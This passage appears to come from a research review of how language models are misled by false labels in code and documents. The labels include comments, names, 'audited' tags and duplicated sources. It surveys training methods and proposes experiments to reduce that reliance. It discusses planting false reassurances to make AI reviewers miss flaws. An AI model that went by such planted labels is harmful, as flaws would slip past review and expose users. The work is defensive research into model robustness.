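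- **Sample size.** Suppose a false label causes a reviewer to miss 14% of the faulty items it would otherwise catch, while chance produces new detections on 4% of items. Detecting this 10-point drop with 80% probability takes about 140 faulty items. For a 5-point drop, with 9% lost and 4% gained, it takes about 400.
- **Reasons.** A detection should count only if the review identifies the actual flaw. Otherwise a reviewer can score by objecting to something else.
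- **The whole pipeline.** The test should put labels in descriptions, commit messages and file names as well as comments, and run them through the same filters as real work. A filter may drop a file before the model sees it.
- **Claims about evidence elsewhere.** Some labels should refer to another file or an outside record. The correct response is to look it up or to report that the claim is unconfirmed.
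- **Separate data for choosing and testing.** A team that compares several remedies should choose one on some of the items and test it on the rest.

The team also has to consider how common each combination is in its own work. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and carry a false reassurance, and that the other 990 are sound. A remedy that raises detection on the faulty changes by 12 percentage points finds about one more flaw. If it also raises the false alarm rate by 2 percentage points, it adds about 20 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a missed flaw would expose customers' data and a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss.

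## Training models to check contents

A team has to apply those remedies to every item it reviews, and most of them helped some models more than others. Training could instead change what a model does by default. The goal is a model that uses accurate labels, notices false ones and doesn't distrust a label just for being there. Its verdict wouldn't depend on the label when the content settles the question. If it couldn't check a claim, as with the "audited" tag, it would adjust its estimate according to how reliable the tag has been.

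### What the training data has to contain

Training a model to resist a collection of false labels teaches it the wrong rule. Suppose a team trains a model to review functions with the comment "input checked" or "input not checked". The model could follow any of three rules. The table shows how often each rule gives the right answer on different training sets, assuming that a careful reading of the code is always right.

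| Training set | Believe the comment | Believe the opposite | Read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false comments | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the comments true | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% of comments true | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Training rewards right answers however the model reaches them. If every comment in a code-review training set is false, the model can get every answer right by assuming the opposite of each comment, which is much easier than reading the code. A model that learned this rule would flag almost every sound function with a reassuring comment. The training set therefore also needs sound functions with true reassuring comments and faulty functions with true warnings, because assuming the opposite gives the wrong answer on both.

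Ordinary code is closer to the last row, where trusting the comment gives the right answer 95% of the time. Learning to read the code instead can therefore add at most 5 percentage points of accuracy, and a model that reads code correctly less than 95% of the time would lose accuracy by switching.

An even mix of true and false comments also has a drawback, because it makes comments useless as evidence and so teaches a model to ignore them. This does little harm when the model can get the answer from the code. But in the earlier example, the "audited" tag rightly lowered the estimated risk that a file was vulnerable from 10% to 2.7%. A model trained on data where the tag was equally common among safe and vulnerable files would learn to leave that estimate at 10%. Training data should therefore make claims true about half the time only if the model can check them, and keep other claims as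 reliable as they are in practice.

### Training on renamed code

Shen and colleagues tried prompts and training to reduce the effect of misleading names on code summaries. One prompt included examples with altered names and correct answers. Another included a warning that names might have been changed and an instruction to replace them with placeholders before answering. Scores on code with accurate names hardly changed, and several scores on code with misleading names improved. But even with the best prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower than they did on code whose names had already been replaced with placeholders. They should have done about equally well if they had made the replacements themselves and worked only from the result, so the misleading names still in the prompt may have continued to influence them.

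For the training experiment, the researchers took three small models and trained one copy of each on code with its original names, one on code with placeholder names, and one on an even mix of the two. The scores measure overlap with a human-written description.

| Model | Training data | Accurate names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original names | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
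| | Placeholders | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| | Even mix | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| | Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| | Even mix | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original names | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | Placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| | Even mix | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on placeholders raised scores on misleading names by 3 to 4 points and lowered scores on accurate names by 1 to 2. The even mix kept most of the accuracy on accurate names and performed just as well when names were missing, but it gained less than 1 point on misleading names. That small gain is expected from the earlier table, because every name in the mix was either accurate or absent, so the best rule was still to trust any name that appeared.

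All nine trained models still did much worse with misleading names than with accurate ones. Part of that gap comes from scoring by word overlap, which favours accurate names. Models scored 1 to 5 points lower with misleading names than with placeholders after training on original names, 2 to 4 points lower after training on placeholders, and 5 to 7 points lower after training on the even mix. So placeholder training seems mainly to have improved the models' summaries of code without useful names, and to have done less to reduce their trust in false ones. Shen and colleagues did not train on false names, because there is no obvious standard for which false names to use.

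Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, used renaming during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They made about 55 million pairs, each with a source file and a copy in which placeholders replaced up to 90% of the names. They trained models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters to turn each version into the other. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on the same amount of text without the pairs.

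The largest model did better on ReCode, a benchmark that alters coding problems without changing their meaning. It solved 45.3% of problems with altered formatting, compared with 34.7% for the ordinary model. But it improved proportionally more on Multipl-E, an ordinary code-completion benchmark, from 16.7% to 23.6%. The training clearly made the model better at coding, but these results don't show that it became less dependent on surface features. The tests also had no deliberately misleading names. *SemRep* (2026) trains models on rewrites that preserve a program's meaning and reports 6.7% better consistency when documentation text, syntax or formatting changes, but these changes aren't false labels.

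### Subtracting the influence of names

An older method tried to keep what is useful in names while removing what misleads. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, called it CREAM and tested it on models that predate today's chat systems. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each function into two inputs, one with only the names and one with everything else. The complete function is a third input.
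2. The model scores every possible answer from each input. Training adjusts it so that the names alone, the code without names, and the three scores combined all lead to the right answer as often as possible.
3. In use, the model adds the three scores but gives less weight to the one based on names alone:

score = code without names + complete function + (1 − α) × names alone

The setting α ranges from 0, which counts the names-only score in full, to 1, which removes it. In one of the researchers' examples, a model had to name a function that sorts an array. When they renamed the array from `arr` to `f`, the model changed its answer from `sort` to `open`, possibly because `f` often stands for a file.

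Suppose `sort` scores 2 from the code without names, 1 from the complete function and 0 from the names alone, while `open` scores 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 from the same three inputs. `open` wins 4.5 to 3 when α is 0, but `sort` wins 3 to 2.5 when α is 0.8.

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on conflicting labels by replacing each name with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset. With CREAM, CodeBERT's average score for naming functions across six programming languages rose from 17.9 to 26.1 out of 100 on the renamed code, and fell only from 40.8 to 40.5 on the original code. In PHP, nearly two thirds of the gain remained with α set to 0, which turns off the subtraction, so most of the gain there came from the training.

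The best α depended on whether the names were reliable. Results on the randomly renamed code kept improving as α rose to 1, while results on the original code peaked at around 0.6 and then fell. Any fixed discount has this limitation because it reduces the weight of accurate and false names alike. To meet the goal, the model would have to discount a name more heavily when the code contradicts it.

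### Rewards from running code

Comments and most names have no effect on a program's output, so running code is an easy way to get correct answers for training. In a common form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, the model writes a program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that this taught models little about what happens inside a program, improving their predictions of variables' final values by only 4%.

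Their method adds a second task. When a program written by the model fails its tests, the model must predict the final value of each variable for a given input:

reward = number of values predicted correctly / number of variables

Suppose the failed program is a version of the function from the start:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    result = sorted(items)
    return result
```

For the input `[3, 1, 3]`, the final value of `result` is `[1, 3, 3]`. A model that trusts the name and predicts `[1, 3]` loses credit. Failed programs may be especially useful because their names often describe the intended program. The method is meant to improve code generation, but it probably trains on some false labels by accident.

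Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in this way and report 15.5% higher accuracy than competing methods at predicting outputs. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and Sha (2026) insert print statements into the code and reward correct values at each step. Their model scored 82.9% on REval, a program-tracing test, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses recorded runs of about 30 million functions. Another model turns each recording into a written explanation, and the model being trained learns from these explanations.

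The reported gains for CodeRL+ and StepCodeReasoner are on ordinary benchmarks, so it isn't known whether this training reduces trust in false labels. The training should help when a model follows a name because tracing the code is too hard, but it may not help in cases like Claude Opus 4.6's, where the model described the code correctly and still kept the false names. Thimmaiah and colleagues point out that work on execution training assumes models absorb the rules of a programming language, and they offer their benchmark with swapped operators as a way to test that assumption.

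### Comments that contradict the code

Some models are trained specifically to detect false labels. *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector for comments that became wrong when a programmer changed a Java function. Given the comment and the old and new code, the detector predicts whether the comment is still accurate. Its training data includes both accurate and outdated comments, so it can't succeed by flagging every comment.

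Reliable examples were hard to collect. An earlier dataset labelled an old comment as wrong whenever a programmer had updated it along with the code. Zhong and colleagues checked 600 of these supposed errors and found that 274 (46%) were not errors. In most of those, the programmer had only added or removed detail. To clean the dataset, they removed trivial edits and then kept a supposed error only if at least two of three language models judged that the comment contradicted the code. This probably removed many bad examples, but it may also have discarded the ones this kind of training needs most, which are real contradictions that the models missed because they relied on the comment.

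The finished detector scored 89.5 out of 100 on F1, compared with 82.8 for GPT-4o given a prompt and four examples. After each round of training, the researchers had GPT-4o write new examples similar to some the detector got wrong. Ten rounds raised the detector's score by about 3 points.

This test does cover conflicting labels, but half of the test comments were outdated. The published figures imply that the detector catches 89% of outdated comments and wrongly flags about 10% of accurate ones. If only 50 of every 1,000 code changes leave a false comment, it would catch about 45 of them and raise about 95 false alarms.

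The detector also sees the old code, which may show that the comment was once true, but a deliberately false comment may never have been true of any version. The test measures whether the detector notices a mismatch, not whether its warning helps a reviewer find more flaws.

### Training against repetition

For documents, Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to stop treating a repeated table as additional evidence. Their method doesn't need correct answers, because it uses the model's own behaviour without repetition as the target:

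1. Take two conflicting tables with named sources. Write one prompt that shows each table once and another that repeats one of them, chosen at random.
2. Give the prompt without repetition to a frozen copy of the model, called the *teacher*, and record the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers.
3. Give both prompts to a trainable copy, the *student*.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities on both prompts move toward the teacher's.
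5. Finish with 200 training steps that use only prompts without repetition, to preserve the original source preferences.

In step 4, training reduces this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 70%, but the student gives it 40% when B's table appears twice. D is then about 0.18, and training raises the student's probability back toward 70%.

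The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The "after" results are averages over seven training runs, with the model also prompted to consider credibility. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
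| Effect of repetition on that preference | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 33.2 | 7.2 |

The first two rows are the basis for the headline claim that the method cuts repetition bias by up to 79.2% and keeps at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The prompt changed along with the model, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training.

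The method makes a model consistent but doesn't improve its judgement of sources. If the teacher trusts a bad source, the student learns to trust it too. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked in their test. Training would be more useful for real collections, where copies are harder to identify.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, leave the answering model unchanged and give it an estimate of each document's credibility. The method converts documents to lists of numbers and measures the distances between them. It assumes that reliable documents lie close to an unseen true document, and therefore close to one another. For documents i, j and k, it estimates document i's distance from the truth as:

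distance from truth = ½ × (distance i–j + distance i–k − distance j–k)

A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its distance from the truth, where distances are averages of squared differences. If documents 1 and 2 are 2 units apart and each is 5 units from document 3, documents 1 and 2 are each 1 unit from the truth and document 3 is 4 units from it. Their scores are 1, 1 and 0.25. The program then either gives the model the scores as descriptions such as "high credibility" or uses them to adjust how much attention the model gives each document.

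Mistral 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions, an ordinary question-answering benchmark, rose from 59.7% to 64.3% when its prompt included CrEst's scores. Gemma 7B improved on most benchmarks but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA. When the researchers put wrong answers into 20% to 80% of the documents for another benchmark, CrEst held up better than a competing method. They didn't test false source names.

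Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable. The formula also favors copies. If documents 1 and 2 are identical and document 3 differs, it puts the copies at a distance of 0 from the truth and so gives them the highest possible credibility. A system that used these scores without removing duplicates could therefore make the error that Schuster and colleagues tried to remove through training.

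### Transfer, cost and claims that can't be checked

Gains on one kind of label may not carry over to another. Training on an even mix of original names and placeholders helped models handle missing names but barely helped with false ones, even though the task was the same. Schuster and colleagues' results are more encouraging because their model handled sources that weren't in its training data, but the questions, the tables and the form of repetition stayed the same. No published study appears to train a model on false comments, for instance, and test it on misleading tool descriptions.

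Checking also takes computing time. Lam and colleagues found that false hints could lead QwQ-32B to write over 12,000 redundant tokens. If a label is false 2% of the time and checking it always reveals the error, the check is worthwhile when relying on a false label would be more than 50 times as bad as spending the extra computing time. Developers could train a model to weigh the two by subtracting a small amount from its reward for each token it writes. The model would then learn to skip checks on labels that were usually right in training, so it would miss more false labels if labels were less reliable in use.

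A model can't check some claims from the material it is given, such as a claim that somebody audited a function. Rewarding only a correct verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable" encourages the model to guess without admitting it. Training would do better to have the model report a probability and to penalise the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. On tagged files with a 2.7% risk, the model would then do best on average by reporting 2.7%. The model would also need training examples in which the right response is to open another file or tell the user that a claim is unconfirmed.

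### Experiments that would test the training

To test whether execution training reduces over-reliance on names and comments, researchers could compare three copies of one model: one with no further training, one trained only with pass-or-fail rewards, and one also trained to predict variables' values. They could use Le and colleagues' existing programs, which have versions with original, placeholder and misleading names, and Lam and colleagues' programs with false comments. Those comments lowered the accuracy of 17 models by an average of 13.5 points when the models answered directly, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the training makes models rely less on names, the gap in accuracy between programs with placeholders and those with misleading names should shrink. If all scores rise but the gap stays the same, the model has only become better at reading code.

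A separate experiment could test different mixes of training data by training copies of one model on the same functions with different comments. One copy would see only false comments, another would see equal numbers of true and false ones, and a third would see the same even mix plus uncheckable claims at realistic rates. A copy without this training would be the control. Researchers would then test every copy on both faulty and sound code, with labels that are accurate, false or absent. The labels tested would be new comments, names and pull request descriptions.

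The copy trained only on false comments should catch many faulty functions with reassuring comments, but also flag many sound ones. The copy trained on the even mix should avoid those false alarms but underuse reliable tags. If the improvements disappear when the labels are names or descriptions, the models have learned only to handle one kind of comment. Developers would then need training examples for every kind of label they expect a model to process.
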